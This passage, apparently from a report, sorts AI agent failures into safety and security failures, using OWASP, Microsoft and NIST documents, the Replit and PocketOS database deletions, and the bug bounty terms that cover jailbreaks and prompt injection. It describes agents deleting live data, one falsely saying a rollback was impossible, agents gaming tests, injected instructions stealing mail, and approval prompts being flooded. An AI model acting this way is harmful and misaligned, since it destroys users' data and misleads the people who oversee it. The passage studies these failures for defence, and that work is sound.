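Both versions cause a loss of availability, so both are security failures under the violation test, but only the planted alert would be one under the adversary test. The same measures limit both failures. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and dividing agents into separate groups so that a bad signal can't reach all of them.

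According to Snyk, the later agents in a cascading failure do their jobs correctly with bad data, whereas a rogue agent works from a changed interpretation of its job, which it can pass on to agents that depend on it. The deletion by Replit's agent wasn't a cascade, because only one agent was involved.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's list for language models includes an entry on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. As Infosecurity Magazine summarizes it, the entry covers a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The entry therefore also covers cases without an attacker, since only manipulated output requires one.

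The entry names three causes, all choices by the people who built the system. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools it doesn't need. Excessive permissions let its tools do more than the job requires, and excessive autonomy lets the agent act without anyone checking. The deleted-database case clearly involves excessive permissions, and also excessive autonomy if nobody had to approve a deletion.

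Treating excessive permissions as a security flaw is a neater way to bring accidents into security than ASI10, the entry on rogue agents. An engineer can read the configuration and find a password that grants too much access before the agent has done anything, without guessing at its goals. Someone can only call an agent rogue after observing its behavior, and they have to know what it was supposed to do.

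However, the higher ranking doesn't show that unprompted damage is becoming more common, because the entry covers both agents that were fooled and agents that made mistakes on their own. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the rise to the spread of agents with memory, tools and permissions in place of simple chat programs. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says in OWASP's announcement that practitioners' votes and the incident data agree most clearly on this entry. But he then recommends limiting what "a fooled agent" can reach, which suggests that he has attacks in mind.

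### Microsoft's division into safety and security

In April 2025, before the Replit incident, Microsoft's testers published a taxonomy that classifies every failure as either safety or security. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) defines a security failure as a loss of the agentic system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. The taxonomy lists 16 security failures and 11 safety failures, and separates those unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

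Its examples of damage without an attacker don't follow these definitions closely:

- Excessive agency is a security failure. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee.
- Misinterpretation of instructions is a safety failure. A user looking at one record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.
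- Prioritization that leads to user safety issues is, as its name suggests, a safety failure. An agent has to add entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room.

The definitions alone might suggest the opposite, because the dismissal harms a person and the two deletions destroy data. Bryan and colleagues define security as protecting the agentic system, and could reply that the database lies outside that system, but the personnel system presumably does too.

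They probably sorted these failures partly by remedy. The dismissal happened because the agent had access it didn't need, which is a familiar problem for a security team. In the "get rid of it" example, the agent was supposed to edit the database and misunderstood a sentence. But the deleted-database case fits both headings, because an agent with permission to delete single records but not tables would have done much less damage.

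Bryan and colleagues treat misalignment as an effect rather than listing it as a failure. It can come from flawed data or models, or from a deliberate attack, so an agent's wrong goal doesn't determine whether the failure behind it belongs to safety or security.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven categories, all concerning attacks or things that make attacks easier, including goal hijacking, malicious plugins and instructions hidden in images. The update draws on 12 months of work by Microsoft's red team, which tests systems by attacking them. This method finds what an attacker can make an agent do, so the lack of new categories for accidental failures doesn't show that agents now have fewer accidents.

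### NIST's request on agent security

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents. The opening summary mentions only hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits", which makes the request sound limited to attacks. But NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) goes on to describe three kinds of risk:

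- attacks on a model during training or use, such as indirect prompt injection
- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor
- models that nobody has compromised but whose behavior may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity

The last of these clearly covers harm with no adversarial input. NIST's examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that engage in specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. The general wording also covers the agent's mistake in the deleted-database case, although that wasn't specification gaming.

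This is an unusually plain use of the violation test, and it differs from NIST's own taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which leaves out failures without an attacker. The request is narrower in other ways, since it concerns agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and generally doesn't seek comments on chatbots or on people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. It therefore covers the deleted database but not the jailbreak or the invented refund.

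A request for comments isn't binding, and the replies don't yet amount to a standard. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. If NIST does this and keeps misbehavior by an uncompromised model as its third kind of risk, controls for that misbehavior could end up in the same catalogs that companies use to defend against intruders.

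The table applies each document to two parts of the Replit incident.

| Document | Deleting the database | Saying that a rollback was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Rogue agents | Rogue agents, if it counts as concealment |
| OWASP's 2026 list for language models | Excessive agency | Misinformation |
| Taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues | Excessive agency (security) or misinterpretation (safety) | Hallucination (safety) |
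| NIST's request | Covered, as a threat to integrity and availability | Covered if it delays recovery of the data |

All four have a place for the deletion, although only Microsoft's taxonomy requires a choice between safety and security.

### The agent as an insider

Security teams already deal with employees who do damage with access they were given. Sotiropoulos calls a rogue agent an insider threat and advises companies to treat odd behavior by agents the same way. Like an employee, an agent has credentials and works inside the company's defenses, so a firewall against outsiders won't stop it.

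The comparison is useful because a company can limit insiders' access without knowing their motives. A clerk who can't open the payroll file can't leak it, whether out of malice, out of carelessness or because a caller tricked him. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, wants agents limited in the same way, with credentials that reach only what the agent strictly needs, expire quickly and are easy to revoke. He tells ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of a whole database, the result is a log entry instead of a breach. These limits also reduce the harm an agent can do when nobody has fooled it.

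A hypothetical example shows why limiting an agent's access is attractive. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs a year, makes a destructive mistake in one of them, and can destroy data worth $500,000. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. Training that halves the error rate saves $250,000, while a password that lets the agent reach only $5,000 worth of data saves $495,000. If an attacker takes over the agent, or the model turns out to have a goal that favors deletion, the old error rate no longer predicts how often the agent will destroy data, but each incident still can't cost more than $5,000.

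In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Drawing on the founder's public account, Storware's *AI Agents and Data Loss* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, and involved no breach, malware or attacker. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) argues that the agent only exposed an existing weakness, and that a misfired scheduled job, a leaked access token or a disgruntled former employee would eventually have done the same.

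The founder, Jer Crane, thought that Railway should have required confirmation, such as typing the name of the thing to be deleted. The Daily WTF doubts this in *Empty Pockets*, because most hosting providers assume that anyone who sends a command with valid credentials means it. It recommends keys with narrow permissions, stored where an agent can't find them. The Daily WTF has the better argument. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, so a confirmation helps only if it has to come from someone other than the agent.

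Microsoft's red team got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. An honest mistake can get through too. The agent in the deleted-database case might mistake live tables for leftover test tables and ask for permission to remove them, and a busy engineer would agree. Microsoft recommends generating the request from the command instead of the agent's description of it, which would show the engineer the names of the live tables.

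The comparison with employees is imperfect. An agent can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices, and it shows none of the personal warning signs that investigators look for in a disloyal employee. The threat of dismissal, which keeps many employees within the rules, does not deter an agent.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

The main objection to relying on permissions is that an agent can do serious harm without exceeding them. Snyk illustrates this with a fictional agent called Indexer, which classifies a company's documents for its internal search engine. Indexer reads a page suggesting that popular documents are the most valuable, and begins ranking documents by how often people open them. Hardly anyone opens security warnings, so they disappear from the search results, and staff handling a later incident miss one they needed. Indexer has deleted nothing and used only the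 access it was given, and investigators find no exploit or broken rule.

In Snyk's story somebody planted the page, but a developer could accidentally cause the same harm by training the agent to maximize clicks. A password with narrower access wouldn't help in either case, because Indexer's job is to rank documents. Restricting permissions works best when the agent never needs to take the harmful action. The agent that dismissed the employee had only been asked for advice, so the company could have removed its power to dismiss people without interfering with its task, but an agent that processes dismissals needs that power.

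Permissions also don't change the model's goals. If training has given a model a tendency to pursue the wrong thing, restricted access limits the damage, but the tendency remains when the company later gives the agent more access. Correcting it requires better training or a different model, and most companies that rent their models can't provide either themselves.

Snyk proposes a manifest, a machine-readable statement of what an agent is for, which other software enforces while the agent runs. This would stop Indexer from reading documents outside its approved collections even if its password allowed it. Snyk acknowledges that manifests are still an emerging practice and can't easily specify which rankings are acceptable. It therefore recommends checking the search results, for example by regularly searching for the security policy to see whether it still appears. Such checks are closer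 to quality control than to access control, although they protect the availability of information.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, rejects the emphasis on limits altogether. He argues in ReversingLabs that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own faults, and that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent produces it anew each time. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. That approach would suit Indexer, whose rankings a company can fix once it notices the problem, but it would have done little to help PocketOS, which lost its backups within nine seconds.

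## What AI bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws in its products, which gives hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal way to pay independent researchers for safety flaws in chatbots' output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Several programs now pay for some of these flaws, but a report that earns thousands of dollars from one may earn nothing from another.

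### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft gives security vulnerabilities in its AI products a severity rating, but marks content problems only as in or out of scope. It rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. If an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is "critical" when the user doesn't have to do anything and "important" when the user has to act first, such as by clicking a link. In the forwarded-mail case, the woman asked her assistant to read the web page, so Microsoft would probably rate the flaw as important. If the assistant had found the same hidden instruction in an incoming email that it processed automatically, the flaw would be critical.

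The severity rating of an attack that extracts information from a model depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a confidential model is rated critical, while reconstructing confidential training records is rated important. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, doesn't count as a vulnerability.

Microsoft classifies the jailbreak case as a content issue. It lists 11 categories of content issues, including hate speech, self-harm and chemical weapons. Directions for making a poisonous gas are in scope only if they contain information that isn't readily available to the public. Microsoft also considers how detailed the answer is and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft doesn't give content issues severity ratings, so its classification doesn't rank a weapon recipe above an insult. It does rank other kinds of issues, placing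 a stolen mailbox above a guessed training record.

Microsoft's content list allows for failures without an attacker, since it attributes harmful content to "system malfunctions or malicious use". But its entry on false information covers only content created with intent to deceive or to manipulate public understanding. Nobody intended the furniture shop's invented refund policy, so a report about it would probably be out of scope.

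Microsoft's older guidance is narrower. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a "bug bar" for machine learning, a table that helps staff judge incoming reports. The research behind it also covered accidental failures, but the bug bar includes only intentional, malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix. One entry, which resembles the shoe-shop customer's school essay, describes a specially crafted query that gets a system to do a task its creator never intended. In the example, outsiders use a face-recognition service to build a deepfake generator. The bug bar classifies this as abuse, and the response is to take down accounts.

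### Google's AI program

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports out of its general abuse program and into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The highest base reward is $20,000, for "rogue actions" in flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini apps. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives a maximum of $15,000 both for the same attacks on less central products and for stealing sensitive data from either group of products. The maximum is $5,000 for enabling phishing, stealing a model or persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI reports since 2023.

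Google's AI bounty program excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google told SecurityWeek that a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because its main goal is to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. That describes the program's scope without defending it. Google's better reason is practical, since it wants people to report bad content through the product's feedback button, which also records the model, the context and other technical details. Its safety teams can then diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training", according to a quote in the news report *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

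SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both say that prompt injection is also out of scope, but this is wrong for many indirect injections. Google's examples of qualifying bugs, which Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* repeats, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarizes all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense only for injections that change nothing except what the model writes. The forwarded-mail case is nearly identical to Google's email example and could earn up to $15,000.

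Google's bug bounty uses "rogue actions" to mean attacks that change a victim's account or data. Google's Secure AI Framework also uses the phrase for accidental actions. The agent in the deleted-database case therefore took a rogue action under the framework's definition, but the bounty would not pay an engineer who reported it as one.

### OpenAI's safety and security bounties

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The company asked researchers to submit those issues through a separate form. In March 2026, it opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose real risks even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

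The new program accepts third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent to do harm or leak private information. OpenAI (2026) requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. The forwarded-mail case fits this description, but "safety" is an odd label for it because an outsider planted an instruction and stole someone's mail.

OpenAI's maximum reward for a flaw depends on whether the company treats it as a safety or a security issue. The safety program pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT. OpenAI raised the rewards in its security program in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.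 OpenAI directs researchers to the security program if a flaw gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions, and its teams may move a report from one program to the other. Moving a critical flaw from the safety program to the security program could quadruple its maximum base reward.

The safety program also covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents that its other categories don't mention, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". This wording doesn't require an attacker, so it could cover the deleted-database case if the agent were an OpenAI product. A reviewer could still object that nobody misused this agent, since the announcement describes the program's goal as protection against misuse and abuse.

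OpenAI's bug bounty excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. For some kinds of harm, OpenAI runs private campaigns instead, such as those on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Feedbagel mentions a later campaign for GPT-5.5. Instructions for making a poisonous gas are a chemical risk, so they might not fit a biological campaign either.

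### Programs that buy jailbreaks

Anthropic pays for "universal" jailbreaks, which consistently get past a model's safety measures across many topics. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for new ones. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. In May 2025, the company raised the maximum to $25,000, for universal jailbreaks that could help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested unreleased safeguards and then moved to an invitation-only successor program, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

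When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it also opened a program to collect reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. The announcements don't mention rewards. Anthropic proposes to judge severity on its draft scale, where each level is several times more serious than the one below. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

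By these standards, the user in the jailbreak case has found very little. He got one question answered after a dozen messages. To claim a reward for a universal jailbreak, he would have to show that the same approach worked on the other questions in the set.

0DIN, a program run by Mozilla, buys flaws in other companies' models. It pays much less for flaws that produce restricted content than for those that give access to a computer or let someone steal the model. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety guardrails to get restricted content, $2,500 for escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code, $5,000 for inserting harmful or misleading material into the data that a model reads or produces, and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

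The program's list also has exclusions for particular models. Jailbreaks that get Claude to give instructions for illicit substances earn no bounty, and for Amazon's Nova the exclusion also covers copyright violations. A jailbreak that produces instructions for poisonous gas would probably still qualify for a bounty if "illicit substances" means only drugs.

Contests also pay for jailbreaks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its testing contest with $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

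Google (2023) excluded reports of harmful answers that are already available online. Microsoft and OpenAI now have similar rules, and Anthropic gives such findings the lowest rating on its scale. These rules make the job harder for reviewers, who must search for the information elsewhere before deciding whether the model revealed anything new.

### The five cases under each program

The table assumes that each program covers the chatbot, assistant or agent. Microsoft's column shows how the company would classify the report, which doesn't guarantee payment.

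| Case | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI's safety program | Anthropic's jailbreak programs | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Content issue, in scope if the directions are hard to find | Excluded | Excluded, unless a private campaign covers it | Only if the method is universal | $500–$1,000 |
| Forwarded mail | Security flaw, probably "important" | Up to $15,000 | Up to $7,500 if it works half the time | Not covered | Possibly $5,000, as content manipulation |
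| Invented refund | Probably out of scope | Excluded | Probably excluded | Not covered | Not covered |
| Invented package | Probably out of scope | Excluded | Possible, case by case | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deleted database | No matching category | Excluded | Possible, if the harm is material | Not covered | Not covered |

It makes sense that no bug bounty pays for reports of the invented refund. The person most likely to find it is a customer, who needs the shop to honor the promise more than they need a reward from the model's developer.

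Excluding the invented package is harder to justify. Suppose a researcher asks a coding assistant the same questions hundreds of times and finds that it keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist. Nobody has registered the name yet, so the assistant's developer could still prevent every theft. Google would treat the flaw as a hallucination. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This flaw arguably meets both conditions, and one possible fix is to have the assistant check its recommendations against a list of reviewed packages. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on the tests can't count on a case-by-case exception.

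### Endless variants

Companies have three main arguments against paying for jailbreaks. One is that the supply never ends, because users can keep rewording a blocked request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks.

A good argument against paying for individual prompts is that a company can pay many times for the same weakness. In an invented example, a company pays $1,000 for every prompt that gets a forbidden answer, and a researcher who words one trick in twenty ways earns $20,000. If the company instead pays $15,000 once for a method that gets answers to ten fixed questions, the researcher earns nothing extra for rewording it. Such a method is roughly what Anthropic defines as a universal jailbreak. A contest such as Gray Swan's limits the cost differently, by fixing the prize money however many jailbreaks people submit.

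A company still has to read the reports it doesn't pay for. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had already complained in March about AI-generated reports of hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). A public bounty for jailbreaks could attract even more reports, because a program can keep generating new versions of a prompt. But the reports Google received were about ordinary software, so the problem isn't unique to jailbreaks. A company can also reduce it without excluding jailbreaks, by limiting who may submit, as Anthropic did with its invitations.

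### Problems without a single fix

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a bounty should pay for bugs that someone can fix directly. An engineer can quickly repair a faulty permission check, but a model's tendency to comply with disguised requests is spread across its training. If the safety team can't do anything specific with a report, it may have little reason to pay for it.

Google's own history weakens this argument. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". Google doesn't expect to remove those features, so it looks for protections that keep people from exploiting them on a large scale. It still paid for reports of abuse risks. A classifier that blocks a family of jailbreaks is the same kind of protection, and Anthropic built one within weeks of the Amazon report in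 June 2026.

Under Anthropic's severity scale, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level if there is no near-term remedy, whereas OpenAI makes exceptions only for flaws that have a discrete remedy. Anthropic's approach is better for deciding how urgently to respond, since a dangerous flaw that nobody can fix soon leaves people exposed for longer. OpenAI's is easier to defend as a rule for spending money, but it may discourage reports of the worst problems.

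A fix can also fail without anyone noticing. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who helped find seven ways to jailbreak large language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also complains that the company didn't answer his messages.

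This is one researcher's account, but the failure he describes didn't require a new variant, because he reused the same prompt word for word. A company could catch such failures by keeping every reported prompt and running it against each new version of its model. This test wouldn't prove that the model resists new wordings, but "resolved" would at least mean that the reported prompt no longer works.

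### Uncertain reproduction

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes reports hard to confirm. For example, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claimed Fable 5 jailbreaks. After examining the researcher's examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

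OpenAI's 50% rule sets a minimum success rate but doesn't specify how many attempts a reviewer should make. An injection that really works 40% of the time should fail the test, but it has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts. In a hundred attempts, its chance of succeeding at least 50 times falls to about 3%. A reviewer therefore needs many more than ten attempts to apply the rule fairly when the true rate is near 50%.

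A low success rate also doesn't make an attack harmless. If a hidden instruction on a popular web page works on 5% of the assistants that read it, and 10,000 people ask their assistants to summarize the page, the attacker gets mail from about 500 of them. A jailbreak user can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

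OpenAI's threshold helps reject flukes, but a company could also do that by asking for enough recorded attempts to establish a success rate. It could then adjust the reward for how much harm that rate would cause. Anthropic's scale is closer to this approach. It gives a jailbreak a low score for ease of weaponization if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score if it works on the first or second try. The number of retries affects the score but doesn't alone decide whether the report counts.

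Ordinary security bounties also require reproducible reports. Anthropic's public security program rejects reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the problem, and OpenAI's security program pays more for high-quality reports. Bounty programs therefore have reason to require better evidence for jailbreaks that may not reproduce reliably, but this uncertainty is a poor reason to exclude all jailbreaks.

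### Legal protection for testers

A bounty also gives researchers permission to test. Without it, they may worry about violating computer-crime law, copyright law or the company's terms of service. Government and company protections for security research don't always cover AI safety research.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of product or its users. Research meant to improve safety therefore qualifies only if it concerns a security flaw or vulnerability.

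Whether the policy protects a researcher who jailbreaks a model may therefore depend on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, which is disputed. A researcher who tests whether a hiring model treats women unfairly has an even weaker claim to protection. Neither is necessarily breaking the law, since typing questions into a public chatbot from an ordinary account may not count as accessing a computer without authority. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

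Copyright law raises a separate problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, such as tests for bias and harmful output. The Office recommended against it, concluding that the obstacles researchers described came more from companies' control over their own platforms than from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't remove them. The decision left researchers dependent on the companies' terms, though it didn't declare their research illegal.

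*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies offer two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules. Under the legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue good-faith researchers, and under the technical one, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for testing. The technical promise is important for jailbreak research because a researcher who repeatedly asks a model how to make poisonous gas looks just like a user the company should ban. Anthropic's public security program partly addresses this problem by requiring testers to register with a HackerOne email address and mark their traffic, which helps the company recognize them.

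*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programs that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a center to pass reports on to every developer affected. Its definition of a flaw covers both safety and security problems, so a researcher wouldn't need to classify a finding before submitting it.

The proposed center would be useful because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. A researcher with seven jailbreaks that affect five companies might have to write 35 reports and follow each company's rules. The center could cut this to seven reports. It would still have to review them, and Google's experience suggests that it would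 need a way to filter out automated submissions.

HackerOne has since created safe-harbor terms for AI research, separate from its general terms for security research. A company that adopts them promises to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized. HackerOne lists the two separately in its record of an older Anthropic disclosure program, where the general safe harbor is marked active and the AI field is blank. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's current terms, because the program no longer accepts reports and directs researchers to the company's newer bounty.

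Companies could offer this protection more widely than they offer money. The arguments about endless variants and missing fixes are about a report's value and don't justify closing the sender's account. OpenAI, for instance, could keep refusing to pay for general jailbreaks and still promise not to ban or sue researchers who report them responsibly.

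## Which team owns which AI risk

Whether a company learns of a fault from a bounty hunter, a customer or its own logs, someone inside the company has to deal with it. A large company usually has several teams that could, each with different tools and powers. Small companies combine some of these teams or lack them.

| Team | Usual work | Usual tools | What it can do on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
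| Security | Keeps attackers out and investigates breaches | Logs, access controls, hired testers | Cancel passwords and disconnect systems |
| Trust and safety | Stops users from abusing the product | Content rules, classifiers, human reviewers | Remove content and suspend accounts |
| Responsible AI | Looks for bias and other harm to people | Impact assessments, fairness tests | Mostly advise, and sometimes hold up a launch |
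| Privacy | Checks that the company handles personal data lawfully | Data inventories, impact assessments | Object to a use of personal data |
| Product engineering | Builds and repairs the product | Code, prompts, quality tests | Change the product or restore an earlier version |

Security teams often keep someone on call at night, while a responsible AI board may meet once a month. But a security team can't always build its own defenses. According to OWASP, filtering a model's inputs and outputs is typically a job for data and model engineers, even when it's meant to stop attacks.

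### From label to queue

Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2024, routes reports by type of problem. Reports of exploitable weaknesses that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability go to the company's product security incident response team. Reports of bias go to a separate ethics channel, and reports of leaked personal data go to a privacy form. The instructions give no route for reporting an answer that is simply false, such as an invented refund policy.

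A problem's severity scale and deadline largely depend on which team's queue it enters. A security team rates a flaw by what an attacker could gain from it, and may have to fix the worst flaws within days. Product engineers weigh a wrong answer against their other defects and planned features. Suppose a company allows seven days to fix a serious security flaw and sixty to fix an ordinary defect. If its chatbot makes the same false promise five times a day, it could repeat the promise 35 times before the security deadline and 300 times before the ordinary one.

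The label can also determine who may stop the product. A chief information security officer can often take a system offline during a suspected attack. For an ordinary defect, the product manager may make that decision while also having a launch date to meet. Staff can correct a wrong label later, as OpenAI does when it moves reports between its two bounty programs, but only if someone on the team that first receives the report notices the mistake.

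### Two cases in one company

Suppose the furniture shop is a large chain with all five teams, and the deleted database held its orders.

The customer with the sofa complains to customer service. A clerk checks the real policy, refuses the refund and closes the complaint as a billing dispute. When the customer sends a screenshot of the chat, the clerk forwards it to security, whose analyst finds no intruder and no altered record. Trust and safety looks for users who break the rules, and this customer hasn't broken any. The responsible AI reviewers tested the chatbot for bias before launch, but a wrong refund period isn't bias. The privacy team has nothing to do because no personal data leaked. The product engineers could make the chatbot look up the policy, but their ticket describes one wrong answer to one customer, so it gets the lowest priority.

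Every team has followed its own rules, but the chatbot is still promising ninety days. Showing that each team was right to reject the case would not help the chain much in court. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim held the airline liable, regardless of which department should have checked the chatbot.

The deleted database gets attention much faster, because missing records might mean an intruder. The security analyst on call takes the case on Monday, spends two days on the logs, and finds that the coding agent deleted the tables with a valid password. Since nobody attacked, the analyst closes the incident and passes it to the engineers. They recover what they can and give the agent a more strongly worded instruction. Nobody reduces what the password allows, because the engineers think passwords are the security team's job and the security team thinks the agent is the engineers' responsibility.

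Real companies plausibly have this gap. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), based on a survey of 113 CISOs, reports that 21% of organizations keep a dedicated inventory of accounts used by software rather than people, and only 14% include those accounts in their access reviews. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern after an AI failure, when organizations tend to fix the immediate problem without examining why their governance allowed it.

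People in the chain also need to know who can stop the agent while the investigation continues. In a poll by ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit, govern and secure information systems, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% didn't know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

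### Proposals for assigning owners

Cisco has proposed dividing "AI security" into five domains because executives may use the phrase to mean different things. It says each domain needs different controls and typically has a different owner. Cisco offers the scheme as a starting point for companies to adapt, so the examples and owners below are one way the furniture chain might apply it.

| Domain | Example | Likely owner |
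|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | Protecting the email assistant from hidden instructions | Security |
| AI for Security | Using a model to spot intruders | Security |
| AI Governance | Deciding which AI services staff may use | Legal, privacy or a committee |
| AI Safety | Keeping the chatbot from giving harmful answers | Product engineering |
| Responsible AI | Testing a hiring model for bias | Responsible AI |

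The scheme should help in a board meeting, where a director asking about AI security may mean any of the five domains. It is less helpful with the deleted database and the refund. The deletion belongs under Securing AI if the fault is the password, and under AI Safety if it is the agent's misreading. The refund fits under AI Safety only if "harmful" includes costing a customer money. Cisco also says each domain involves different threat actors, but the refund case has none. A reader commenting on the proposal asks where preventing prompt injection belongs, and who decides when governance policies conflict with the use of AI for security.

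OWASP advises people whose main job is security to master that first, then move on to bias, performance and the use of AI. Their instinct for what can go wrong may help the colleagues responsible for those areas. The advice is sensible because a good security analyst isn't automatically a good judge of fairness. OWASP also identifies measures that serve both safety and security, since a model can behave unsafely without being attacked. These include human oversight, minimal permissions and continuous validation (repeatedly testing whether the model still works correctly). Two teams may therefore depend on the same approval step, and they need to agree on who maintains it.

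A company can also assign owners to parts of the system rather than to kinds of failure. OWASP recommends diagramming how data, instructions and actions flow through a system, then naming an owner or supplier for each model, prompt, data source and tool. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a more formal version, the AI Defense Matrix, which he developed with Sounil Yu. The matrix is a grid with eight classes of AI asset on one axis and the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as protecting, detecting and recovering, on the other.

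This approach would probably have caught the problem with the database, because someone would have owned the agent's password before the agent misused it and would still own it after security closed the incident. It works less well for the refund. The policy's owner is easy to find if the chatbot consults a written policy, but if it makes up answers without one, the problem is the missing policy, which an inventory of existing parts won't show.

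### What surveys say about ownership

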